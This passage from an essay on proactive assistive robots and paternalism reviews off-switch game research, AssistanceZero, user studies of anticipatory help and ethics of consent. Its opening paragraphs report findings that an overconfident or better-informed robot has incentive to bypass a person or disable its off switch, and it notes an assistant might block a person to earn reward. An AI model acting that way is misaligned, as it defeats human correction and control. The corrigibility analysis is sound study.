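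A robot that is certain about a person's preferences gains nothing by deferring to her, and if it thinks she sometimes decides badly, it does better to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that with a person of limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. A robot whose forecasts are overconfident therefore makes more mistakes and has less reason to let anyone correct them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, though, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. More doubt made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

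The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

A robot that knows something a person doesn't may have reason not to defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot has read that the milk is out of date, but Ruth can't make out the small print. She would sensibly tell it to keep the milk, so the robot may do better by throwing it out without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) finds that limited communication between the two can make a robot defer less, though it never lowers the payoff they can expect together. A robot can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, but the paper finds that giving her somewhat more information,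 or the robot somewhat less, can also make it defer less.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) makes two more basic objections. A robot might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn what the person actually prefers. If Ruth accepts tea out of politeness, her yes doesn't show the robot that she wanted it.

### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Even so, most experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer.

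In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players gain a point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point for each one that takes it further away. Because the gain g and the loss c are equal, the simple threshold for placing a block is a 0.5 probability that it is correct.

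PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network predicts the plan, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search through possible sequences of moves uses both predictions to choose an action. Working with a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the builder took from 200 to 158.

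Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house with different assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate that expert. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They particularly liked that after someone corrected it by removing one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

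This is strong evidence that the approach can work with a huge number of goals, but Minecraft is an easy place to test it because players can remove a wrong block in one move and the person has a plan that defines success exactly. Ruth has no such plan for her afternoon. The simulated builder also has to behave like a real one. Models based only on efficient building predicted people's actions badly, and the best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

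The shared reward also mattered. To make PPO less passive, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might keep the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. A care robot that earns credit for each task it completes would have the same incentive to reach the kettle before Ruth does.

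*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that algorithms such as AssistanceZero do well in practice but have not been proven to learn optimal play, and that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general. It proposes learning methods for a narrower class, communication games.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what the robot learns from an action depends on how the person behaves overall. If Ruth acts as though the robot weren't there, a teapot on the counter at half past three means she is about to make tea. Once she knows the robot watches for such signs, she may put the teapot out at lunchtime as a hint that she will want tea later. A robot that still expects her to behave as if she were alone will then make the tea two hours early.

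## Do people prefer a robot that anticipates, and does it serve them better?

Ruth might enjoy having her tea ready at four even if it saves her no time, and a robot that saves her ten minutes a day could still annoy her. Experiments on robot initiative therefore need to measure people's preferences separately from how well the work gets done. Comparing their results also requires knowing what each robot did, because papers use the labels "reactive" and "proactive" differently.

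### Laying a tray together

In 2016, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people aged 18 to 35 arrange objects on a food tray with a two-armed robot. Each task involved four or six objects, and one of them started in an area where only the robot was allowed to reach. The robot helped in one of three ways:

- on request, when the person asked for help aloud;
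- reactively, when the next step was taking longer than expected;
- proactively, whenever it could move something without getting in the person's way.

Everyone did two tasks in each mode and ranked the modes at the end.

| Mode | Robot's moves, four objects | Robot's moves, six objects | Ranked first by | Ranked last by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | about half | about half | 4 | 3 |
| Reactive | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 | 14 |
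| Proactive | 2.2 | 3.0 | 13 | 1 |

People finished sooner and waited less with the proactive robot than when they had to ask for help. Part of this difference came from a few participants who asked the robot to do everything it could, although people move objects far faster than it does. Tasks took about as long with the proactive robot as with the reactive one, but the proactive robot did more of the work. In the four-object task, the person and the proactive robot also moved at the same time more often, which is a usual sign of a fluent team.

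Participants rated interaction quality about the same for the on-request and proactive robots, and lower for the reactive one, which some called lazy or hesitant. So they were happy to let the robot take the initiative if it helped all the time, but they would rather choose when it helped than have it wait until they were stuck.

The reactive robot was at a disadvantage in this task. One object was out of bounds, so nobody could finish without the robot, and its waiting only wasted time. In Ruth's flat, a wait can at least give her time to put the kettle on herself.

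The proactive robot's task was easy, however, because Baraglia and colleagues had given the robot the layout of the finished tray, so it didn't have to infer whether the person wanted a cup moved. A robot has little reason to ask or wait when its help is almost certain to be wanted.

### A tower built from memory

*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* used a harder task. Eighteen adults (average age 33) looked at a pattern of seven colours for 30 seconds, then built it from memory as a tower of toy bricks. Each layer needed four bricks of one colour, and the fourth was always on the far side of the table, so a person working alone had to get up for it.

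Everyone built one tower alone, one with a small wheeled robot in what the paper calls a "reactive" mode, and one with the same robot in a proactive mode. In the reactive mode, the robot would fetch a brick or name the next colour if asked. In the proactive mode, it fetched the fourth brick of a layer as soon as the person had placed the first, and it flashed red and said "Error" when they chose a wrong colour.

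People built fastest alone, and took about equally long with either kind of help (p = 0.47 for the difference). Yet 12 of the 18 participants preferred the proactive robot, 5 preferred to ask for help, and one preferred working alone. Fourteen judged the proactive robot the most useful.

Their other ratings help explain why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the physical demands at 3.2 when they worked alone and 1.6 with the proactive robot. The robot took longer to bring a brick than they would have taken to fetch it, but they could stay in their chairs. Ruth finds it much harder to get up than these participants did, so she would probably accept an even longer wait.

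Participants also felt about as much in control with the proactive robot (6.0 out of 7) as when they had to ask (6.2). But the minority who preferred asking gave control as their reason. An average can hide such a minority, and giving everyone the same mode will annoy some users.

The experiment provides less evidence about accuracy. Participants made 6 mistakes in total when working alone and 10 with help on request, although they believed they had made 12 and 6. Each mode had its own colour pattern, the same for everyone, so the pattern used with help on request may have been harder to remember. It would be worrying if the help itself made people both less accurate and more confident.

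The robot's timing was also better than an autonomous robot's would be, because an operator three metres away controlled it while participants believed it was acting on its own. This let the researchers study the timing of help without the robot's mistakes affecting the results. The result therefore applies to a robot that is nearly always right about what is needed, whereas the best system in Patel and Chernova's simulated homes got only about half of its preparatory moves right when the resident could undo them.

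### Why the two results don't conflict

In the tray experiment the proactive robot saved time, while in the tower experiment any help from the robot lengthened the job. The results differ because only the tower experiment compared the robot's help with people working alone. In the tray experiment, Baraglia and colleagues didn't allow participants to reach every object, so they could compare the proactive robot only with other ways of using the robot. Participants who could reach everything might well have been faster alone.

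The two experiments also seem to disagree about control, partly because they use the word "reactive" differently. Baraglia's reactive robot watched for trouble and then stepped in, while the reactive robot in the tower experiment waited for a request. Preferences were nearly the same between the two modes that the experiments share. With the tray, 13 people preferred proactive help and 4 preferred help on request, compared with 12 and 5 with the tower.

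*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that in a 2017 article by Baraglia's group, most participants preferred to control when the robot helped. But in the group's 2016 paper, which used the same three modes, 12 of 18 people chose to let the robot take the initiative rather than control it themselves.

These samples are small. If two thirds of 18 people prefer something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who prefer it runs from about 41% to 87%. It is fairly safe to conclude that many healthy adults like a robot that helps unasked with a task assigned to both person and robot, but the exact percentage could be very different in another group.

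### Who adapts to whom?

A team can also become fluent because the person adapts to the robot. One of Baraglia's participants said she moved more slowly with the reactive robot than she would have alone, to give it time to help. Another, working with the proactive robot, moved objects into the shared part of the table so the robot could reach them.

*Visual Proactivity* (2026) studied a robot that deliberately influences people. The robot used visual cues, without speaking, to show participants what it intended to do, and they tended to adjust their choices to fit its plan. The paper reports smoother and more efficient collaboration.

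Smooth coordination is welcome when two people, or a person and a robot, only need to avoid reaching for the same cup. But a high score for fluency doesn't show that the robot served the person's own plan. If Ruth's robot starts laying the table at six and she gives up her planned walk so she can eat then, the evening goes smoothly, and she may even rate the robot highly.

### A robot that joins the conversation

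The robot in *When May I Help You?* helped mostly by talking, rather than by moving objects as in the tray and tower experiments. Twenty-eight pairs of people tried to solve four puzzles in an escape room with a child-sized humanoid. For half of the pairs, the robot passed on scheduled hints but otherwise spoke only when someone said its name. For the other half, it responded to everything anyone said, and after 90 seconds of silence it asked how they were getting on and whether it could help.

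The talkative robot had about 98 exchanges with each pair on average, compared with 29 for the robot that waited. Ten of the 14 pairs with the talkative robot solved the room, compared with 13 of 14 with the other. The paper reports this as a trend that falls short of significance (p = 0.077), but the calculation appears to treat all 56 people as separate results, although partners share one. If we count pairs instead, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.33. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 50 pairs per group, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the talking did any harm.

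There was no overall difference in how people rated the two robots either. Differences appeared when the researchers divided participants by experience and personality:

- People with no experience of robots found the talkative robot more competent and felt less discomfort with it.
- People who had worked with robots before thought the one that waited was more intelligent.
- People who had experience with language models solved the first two puzzles faster with the robot that waited. The second puzzle took them under 10 minutes on average, compared with 15 with the talkative one.
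- Introverts rated the talkative robot as more competent, while extroverts found the one that waited more likeable.

The paper concludes that people want a robot that makes up for what they lack, so someone who feels lost welcomes a robot that leads, while someone who feels at home wants it to wait. This is plausible, but four traits, two groups per trait and about a dozen measures allow nearly a hundred comparisons, and around five would look significant by chance. The paper reports nearly twenty significant differences, so some of the pattern may well be real. It would still be rash to rely on any single difference, particularly as some groups had fewer than ten people.

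The experiment tests unrequested talk more than anticipation, because the robot joined in whatever a pair was saying without predicting that they would get stuck.

### Help that goes too far

Earlier work varied how much the robot takes over once it decides to help. In 2019, Peng and colleagues compared three levels of proactivity in a service robot that supported people's decisions while a hidden operator controlled it. *Was that successful?* (Kraus, Schiller and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants found the medium level more appropriate and more helpful.

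Kraus, Betancourt and Minker (2022), in *Does It Affect You?*, tested four levels of proactivity in a small humanoid robot that tutored students. The students had four minutes per problem to work out the rule behind a set of drawings. At the lowest level, the robot gave hints only on request. At the second, it said it had a hint and asked whether the student wanted it. At the third, it gave the hint without asking. At the highest, it gave the solution and selected the answer on the student's screen.

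Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.80, 5.70 and 5.77 for the first three levels and 5.26 for the highest. Kraus and colleagues conclude that highly proactive behaviour harms trust. The lower trust at the highest level is consistent with Peng's result, but the differences between levels weren't statistically significant, and each level had only about nine or ten of the 37 students. Ruth's robot might well lose her trust if it made her decisions for her, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

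The study also varied when the robot stepped in. In one half of the session, it did so when software detected signs of confusion or frustration in the student's face, and in the other half, at a randomly chosen moment. Students who got the full solution found the robot harder to understand and less usable when it responded to their faces. This is surprising, because one would expect help at a moment of difficulty to be more welcome than help at random.

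Kraus and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't make sense of the timing. Nobody had told them that the robot was reading their expressions, so its answer seemed unprompted. The software may also have misread them. It treated a lowered brow as a sign of confusion, but people also frown when they are concentrating, which is a bad time to give them the answer. Either problem could arise with Ruth. If the robot brings her water because she looked tired, it should probably tell her that.

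### Trust in an assistant that checks on you

The study that mentions Peng's robot tested a software assistant for do-it-yourself projects, which guided beginners through building a wooden key rack. A proactive version asked them how each stage had gone and, prompted by sensors in an electric drill, whether the drilling had worked. It also offered help after three minutes of inactivity. Of the 26 people in the analysis, 12 used this version and 14 used one that only answered requests.

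Trust rose significantly over the session only in the proactive group, and Kraus and colleagues conclude that proactive dialogue builds trust better. This doesn't follow, because average trust at the end didn't differ significantly between the proactive group (4.52 out of 5) and the other (4.18). The measure of change is also doubtful, because participants rated their trust in automated systems in general at the start, but their trust in this assistant at the end. The tutoring study measured growth in trust in a similar way.

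Women, who had less experience with some of the tools, were more satisfied with the proactive version (6.3 out of 7) than with the other (5.1). Men tended to be less satisfied with the proactive version, and Kraus and colleagues suggest that they may have felt patronised. There were only 10 men, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the difference between beginners and experienced people in the escape room.

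### When people help each other

Unrequested help can also go wrong between people. An offer of help implies that the helper thinks the other person can't manage, or at least would manage less well, and the recipient may feel this as a threat to their view of themselves. Harari, Parke and Marr (2022), in *When Helping Hurts Helpers*, studied this threat at work. They compared reactive help, which a colleague has asked for, with anticipatory help, which someone offers before being asked. (Their "anticipatory" help would include both the glass at eleven and the glass at two, since Ruth requested neither.)

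The university news story *When Helping Hurts the Helper* (Maryland Today) reports that offering help before a colleague asks can backfire on the helper, especially one with higher standing on the team. A manager who steps in unasked seems to be judging the colleague, unlike an equal who does the same.

A robot's help should be less threatening than a manager's, much as Ramnauth and colleagues expected, because a robot has no career to advance and no obvious rank. But a care robot can get authority from other people. If Ruth's daughter bought it and her doctor set its rules, Ruth may take a glass of water from the robot as a message from them. The finding is therefore likely to apply more to a robot that monitors her for someone else than to one she chose and set up herself.

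The harm would also differ from that to a colleague, who may lose goodwill when their help backfires. Ruth's resentment doesn't harm a robot, but she might ignore it, hide her habits from it or switch it off, and then it can't help her with the needs she does want it to meet.

Helpers need not always wait for a request. Marr points out in Maryland Smith (2021), a publication from her business school, that people often don't realise they need help, and a helper may notice first. She hopes the research will make people think about how they offer help. For Ruth, "I'm making tea, would you like some?" is easier to accept than a remark about how little she has drunk.

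People may also find it easier to ask a robot for help than a person, as most of San Martin and colleagues' volunteers expected. In the tower experiment, 88% of participants asked the robot for a brick at least five times, and Baraglia's participants had their robot do about half the work. They had permission to ask and knew exactly what the robot could do, which makes asking easier. Still, people's reluctance to ask seems a weaker reason for a robot to anticipate their needs than their failure to notice some of those needs.

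### Can help make someone less able?

A person may like a robot's help and finish a task sooner with it, but still lose the ability to do the task without it. None of the robot experiments above tested for this. The tutoring study recorded how focused the students felt, but we can't infer from that whether those who received the answer could solve the next problem alone.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment without robots. In a controlled trial published in 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer had nursing-home residents practise a simple jigsaw puzzle. Some residents were helped with the puzzle, others were only encouraged, and a third group received neither help nor encouragement. When everyone later did the puzzle alone, the residents who had been helped did worse than those who had only been encouraged.

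Help could have had this effect in two ways. The residents who received it got less practice, because someone else placed some of the pieces. They may also have concluded that the helper thought they couldn't do the task, and tried less hard. Losing practice matters just as much when the helper is a robot. If a robot always fills Ruth's kettle, she stops lifting it. The implied judgement may matter less from a robot, for the same reason that a robot may be less threatening than a manager.

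These residents resemble Ruth much more than the young adults who worked with robots do. But a jigsaw puzzle is new to most people, so the experiment measured how well the residents learned it. Ruth has been making tea for 70 years, and she could take much longer to lose that skill. Help can also preserve ability. If carrying a full saucepan would exhaust her, a robot that carries it may leave her enough energy to do the rest of the cooking.

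The comparison with encouragement suggests that a robot could reduce the risk by leaving some of the task to the person. Robbie anticipates that Brian Marquis may forget to exercise and prompts him, but Brian still does the exercise himself. Ruth's robot could put the mug and teabag within reach and let her make the tea. How early a robot acts and how much of the task it takes over are separate choices, although a robot that acts before Ruth has started can more easily do the whole task.

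### What a trial at home would have to measure

The studies with the tray, the tower, the escape room, the tutoring and the key rack each lasted a single session. Participants knew the goal, most of them were young or middle-aged, and a needless offer of help interrupted them for a few seconds. Over a year at home, Ruth would get used to the robot, learn what mistakes it makes and perhaps forget how she managed before it came. *Visual Proactivity* leaves the long-term effects on trust and satisfaction to future studies, and long home trials that compare the modes are hard to find. Robbie stays in the home of the couple it helps, but the evidence is a news story about that one household, with no comparison group.

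A useful trial would follow frail people for months and compare anticipatory with reactive help from the same robot, keeping its speed and manner constant. Researchers could count unmet needs, the actions people reverse, and the days they switch the robot off. They should ask about preferences near the beginning and at the end, because novelty may make the robot more popular in a single session than it would be by the sixth month.

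They would also have to test what people can still do without the robot, for example by timing how long Ruth takes to make tea with it switched off. For this measure, it would be better to randomly assign each household to one mode than to alternate modes week by week in the same home, even though this requires many more robots. If anticipatory help weakens a skill, the loss could carry over into the reactive weeks and make both modes look equally harmful.

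## Is it wrong to help a person before they ask?

A year-long trial might show that Ruth likes having her tea ready at four and can still make it herself when the robot is off. But she could object that nobody asked her. Good results don't answer this objection, because her complaint is that the robot made a decision that was hers to make.

### Mill's bridge

The best-known form of her complaint is the argument against paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices without their consent for their own good. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill holds in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for using power against their will.

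Mill allows one kind of interference. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill adds a restriction that matters for any robot that acts on forecasts. If the man might fall but isn't certain to, people should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think.

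Forecasts are rarely certain. Under the expected-value rule, Ruth's robot should move a shopping bag from the top of the stairs once the chance that she will trip over it reaches about 5%. Mill could probably accept that, since moving a bag is very different from seizing someone. But he couldn't accept the robot blocking her from the stairs at the same probability, even if the expected benefit was large; it should tell her about the bag instead.

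Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines paternalism by three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y if

- X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
- X does so without Y's consent, and
- X does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

When the robot brings Ruth a glass of water at eleven, it meets the second and third conditions, because she hasn't consented and it acts for her good. It's doubtful that the robot meets the first condition, limiting her liberty, because she can ignore a glass on the table. Hiding her sherry would be a closer case. Dworkin considers a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and he leaves open whether she limits his liberty.

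*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more widely, to include interference with a person's decision-making. By this definition, the robot could be paternalistic even about the glass if it repeated its reminder every ten minutes until Ruth gave in.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, defended only a soft form of paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or briefly while it finds out whether it is. A hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop people who know exactly what they are doing. In Dworkin's version of the bridge case, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist holds him back until someone finds out whether he knows about it, then lets him cross if he still wants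 to.

Ruth's day contains both kinds of case. On warm mornings she forgets to drink rather than choosing not to, so a soft paternalist can accept the robot bringing her a glass of water and a reminder. From late afternoon onwards she drinks less on purpose, so that she can sleep through the night. Once the robot has told her about the risk, a soft paternalist has to leave her alone. The robot could still correct a factual mistake, such as a belief that soup contains no fluid, but her preference for a good night's sleep isn't one.

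### What does it take to refuse?

If Ruth can turn down the help, it's hard to see what it interferes with. In the chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, Mill calls it a great misunderstanding to read his doctrine as one of "selfish indifference", in which people keep out of one another's lives. An offer of water is compatible with everything he says about liberty.

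But some help is difficult or impossible to refuse. Ruth can refuse a glass of water by leaving it on the table, but she can't refuse a phone call the robot has already made to her daughter, because she can't undo what her daughter has learned. She can refuse watered-down sherry only if she tastes the difference. And if the robot reports every untouched glass to her doctor, she can't refuse the water without her doctor being told.

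Refusing help takes effort. If a robot wrongly guesses that a person wants water ten times a day, the person has to say no ten times, and some people would rather drink it than keep refusing. A robot that acts at a lower confidence threshold will guess wrongly more often, so the fact that the person could have refused is a weaker justification for its actions.

### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would find something objectionable even in a robot whose help Ruth always welcomed. He thinks people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. Arbitrary here means uncontrolled. Anyone who has uncontrolled power over another person dominates that person, whether or not the power is used.

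Pettit and other defenders of this view of freedom, known as republicans, usually illustrate it with a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. They deny that this slave is fairly free, or that he becomes freer as he learns to stay on his master's good side. Both would follow if freedom were only the absence of interference. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit traces the republican idea to the Romans, for whom being free meant not having a boss.

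A slave would be much better off if his master foresaw his every wish and was never mistaken, but he would still have a master. Similarly, a robot's forecasts can improve from 75% to 99% accuracy without changing who controls the robot.

The master in Ruth's flat would be a person or a company, since the robot follows settings that somebody chose. If the manufacturer can lower the confidence threshold overnight, or her daughter can let the robot lock the front door, they have power over Ruth even if they never use it. Rather than rely on their goodwill, the republican remedy is to limit what they can change without her, or to reduce how much she depends on the robot.

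Power over someone is not necessarily domination if that person controls it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob is following her instructions when he refuses to give her the key that evening.

Republicans disagree about what control requires. Some think effective rules are enough if everyone concerned knows them, while others think the people concerned must control the power themselves. The care protocol on the Marquises' wall partly meets the first requirement. To meet the second, Brian and Brenda must also be able to change the protocol.

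Pettit's argument doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. A robot could follow rules that Ruth knows and still correct her posture all day, which she would have good reason to resent. Critics also point out that children depend on their parents' largely unchecked power, and that this relationship is usually valuable. The argument also doesn't depend on whether a robot acts before or after Ruth asks, because a purely reactive robot that could lock her front door would put the same people in charge of her.

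### When waiting is wrong

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) presents the argument for paternalism that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The case for early help can rest on a weaker claim. If the robot has good evidence at eleven that Ruth will be unwell by two, and a glass of water would prevent it, waiting until two allows a foreseeable and easily avoidable harm.

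Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, base a duty to help on human dignity. They think each person's dignity gives others negative duties, such as not to harm her or block her choices, and positive duties, such as to protect her where she is vulnerable and to support her in acting for herself. Breaking a negative duty violates her dignity, while failing in a positive duty neglects it. Doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid violating anyone's dignity, but a person whom everyone leaves alone typically suffers neglect.

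Laitinen and colleagues can say that a robot ought to protect people and support their choices without claiming that it has duties. A clock ought to show the right time in the same sense, though we don't blame it when it is slow. Responsibility for the robot lies with those who make, sell, own and regulate it. So if a designer could give the robot a reliable forecast of dangerous dehydration but makes it wait for symptoms, the designer has to justify that choice.

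The duties can conflict, because protecting Ruth may restrict what she can do. Laitinen and colleagues consider both too much safety and too much risk to be mistakes. The duty to act early is strong when she might fall downstairs and weak when she might get a dry mouth.

Noticing matters more in care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. The virtue of the first phase is attentiveness. Tronto would say that a carer cares badly if he always helps promptly when asked but never notices a need himself.

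The last phase stops this from justifying any help the carer thinks best. Tronto wants carers to attend to the person's position as she expresses it, not to imagine what they would want in her place. A robot that puts the glass down and leaves skips this phase. GAP, Patel and Chernova's planner, makes a start on the phase by treating a mug that Ruth puts back as a sign that she didn't welcome the move. But it doesn't find out why she put it back, and she may have been annoyed about something else. Laitinen and colleagues also distinguish taking care of people from caring about them, which they think requires an empathy that robots lack. So a robot can do some of the noticing, but it's doubtful whether this makes it attentive in Tronto's sense.

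### Who decides what Ruth needs?

The duty to act early presupposes that someone knows what Ruth needs. David Wiggins argues in *Claims of Need* (1985) that, roughly, a person needs something if she will suffer harm without it in any realistic and acceptable course of events. On this account, Ruth needs fluid even when she doesn't want any, because her needs depend on what would in fact harm her, while her wants depend partly on what she believes.

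Needs often outweigh wants when different people's claims conflict. Harry Frankfurt defends a principle of this kind in *Necessity and Desire* (1984): if one person needs what another merely wants, the first has the better claim to it. Because this principle is about two people competing for the same thing, it doesn't justify overriding Ruth's wish to sleep for the sake of her own need for fluid.

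Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and Artificial Intelligence*, want designers to build needs into AI systems explicitly, because they think the industry tends to produce machines that serve wants. They also see danger in doing so, because there is no agreed definition of a need (health care alone has at least five interpretations), and a system that watches someone may conclude that she is satisfying one need when she would describe what she is doing quite differently. They think it unrealistic to expect developers to recognise other people's needs reliably by talking to them or watching them. Development economists tried something similar with very poor people and failed. Human and Watkins mean to open a discussion, and they don't settle who should decide when the system and the person disagree.

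Part of the disagreement is factual, and a doctor knows more than Ruth about how much fluid her kidneys need and what happens if she gets less. But the doctor has no special knowledge of how much an unbroken night's sleep is worth to her, so that part of the decision should stay with her.

It would also be dishonest to avoid the disagreement by claiming that Ruth "really" wants the water. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin accepted that coercing someone for their own good may occasionally benefit them, but he rejected the claim that it isn't coercion because their true self has already agreed. If the robot ever overrides Ruth, its log should record that it overrode her.

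### London and Heidari's account

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to define when an AI system really assists someone. They object to the Carnegie Mellon survey that defined assistance by the user's goals. That definition covers help with goals that hardly matter to the person, and it places no moral limits on the means. Their own account starts from what a person is able to do and to be:

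b = f(x; s, c)

x stands for Ruth's resources, such as her kettle and her robot, s for the society she lives in, and c for her own characteristics, such as a weak grip. The function f is a way of using the resources, and b is the resulting pattern of activities and states, such as cooking lunch safely. All the patterns she could achieve make up her freedom, Q. Those that keep her above a minimum of health, bodily integrity, control over her surroundings and so on make up her real freedom, Q*.

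Ruth judges these patterns by her considered values, v, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing preferences. They don't add her values up into a single score. Suppose she cares about independence and company, and rates her options for lunch like this:

| Option | Independence | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Cook for herself | 8 | 3 |
| Go to the lunch club | 4 | 9 |
| Have a meal delivered | 3 | 3 |

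Cooking gives her more independence than a delivered meal and the same amount of company, so she has no reason to choose delivery. The remaining two options are her best, and since neither is better than the other on both values, it is up to her to choose between them.

London and Heidari say an interaction is permissible only if it meets two conditions. It must leave Ruth some way to live above the basic minimum, and for each of her best options it must leave her something at least as good on every value. Suppose the robot starts cooking at half past eleven every day and keeps her out of the kitchen. She can still go to the lunch club, but she has lost the option that scored 8 for independence, and the extra company at the club doesn't make up for it. This breaks the second condition, however good the food is. If the robot instead lifts down the heavy pan and leaves the cooking to her, her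 independence might rise to 9. She then has a better option and has lost nothing, which London and Heidari count as a meaningful benefit. A convenience that advances neither her basic capabilities nor her considered values is only a weak benefit.

They do allow some paternalism. In an example they adapt from another philosopher, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way. The other drags him off. This is justified under four conditions:

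- the helper knows what the person would choose after informed reflection;
- the person is ignorant of a fact that would change their choice;
- there is no way to tell them in the circumstances;
- the burden of the intervention doesn't outweigh the risk of leaving them alone.

If Ruth is about to swallow her evening tablets at breakfast, the robot can usually meet the first two conditions but not the third, since it can say "those are for tonight". The glass at eleven fails the third condition more clearly, because the robot has three hours to tell her about the forecast. A long lead time makes early help more useful, but it also removes the best excuse for acting without asking, so a forecast for the afternoon almost never justifies grabbing someone the way an emergency can.

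Their list of moral failures includes several ways the same robot can wrong someone. Suppose Ruth's daughter installs a robot that reports on her mother's movements. If Ruth cares more about privacy than safety and her daughter overrules her, this is unjustified paternalism. It becomes coercion if the daughter threatens to stop helping unless Ruth accepts the robot, and deception if she conceals what it records. The manufacturer exploits Ruth if it uses the robot's forecasts to sell her things she has no use for. Domination, in their sense, is the broadest failure, and occurs when someone has enough power over Ruth to get her to do what that person wants, regardless of her values. They focus on people who use such power for their own ends, so a master who always served Ruth's values might escape their criticism, though not Pettit's.

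The account covers one interaction at a time and treats the person's characteristics as fixed during it, so it tends to miss gradual harm, such as the loss of ability that help seemed to cause in the nursing-home experiment. London and Heidari also limit it to adults who are competent to make their own decisions.

### Three kinds of consent

Ruth can't request help that she hasn't thought of, but there are other ways for her to agree to it.

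A person can consent to help in advance. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs software before a night out to stop himself sending messages while drunk. This is acceptable because he set it up himself, for behaviour he could foresee, and because the restriction is limited. Ruth might tell the robot to bring water on warm mornings. She has then agreed to a general rule, which may not suit every warm morning. If she refuses a particular glass, her refusal should count for more than her earlier agreement, unless, like Andrea, she asked the robot in advance to ignore her refusals.

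When Ruth hasn't said anything, the robot or its designers may presume that she would agree. Some philosophers justify paternalism this way. They argue that we all know we could become depressed, so we would all agree to brief interventions against suicide. This is convincing when almost everyone would agree, as with calling an ambulance for someone unconscious, but much less so for sherry, on which people differ. Presuming consent also requires a second forecast. If the robot is 75% sure that Ruth will run short of water and 80% sure that she would agree to the glass, and the two are independent, there is only a 60% chance that both are true.

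A robot can also act without asking and treat a person's silence as consent. Research on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, gives reason for caution. Many employees don't join a pension plan when they have to sign up, but more of them save when the employer enrols everyone automatically and lets them leave easily. Many apparently accept whatever happens by default, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want. Silence is enough consent for making a cup of tea, because a mistake would matter little, but not for calling the person's doctor.

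### People who cannot ask

Someone with dementia, such as Brian Marquis, may not remember that he hasn't eaten, recognise hunger, or know there is anyone to ask. A robot that waits for him to request lunch leaves him a choice he isn't in a position to make. A reactive robot does better, but it can act only after he has missed the meal. This is the strongest moral case for anticipation, and it is consistent with soft paternalism because Brian doesn't choose to go without lunch.

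Dementia also weakens the main safeguard on unrequested help, which is the person's ability to refuse it. People who can't ask for help have the strongest claim to getting it early, but they are often the least protected against help they don't want, because they may also be unable to refuse it or may not understand what the robot is offering.

When someone can't make a decision at all, London and Heidari cite the legal standard of substituted judgment, which goes back at least to 1860 in English law. A proxy tries to decide as the person would have, given her goals and values. Critics reply that proxies often don't know what she would have wanted. A robot with years of records has a similar problem, because the habits it has learned may not reflect what she valued.

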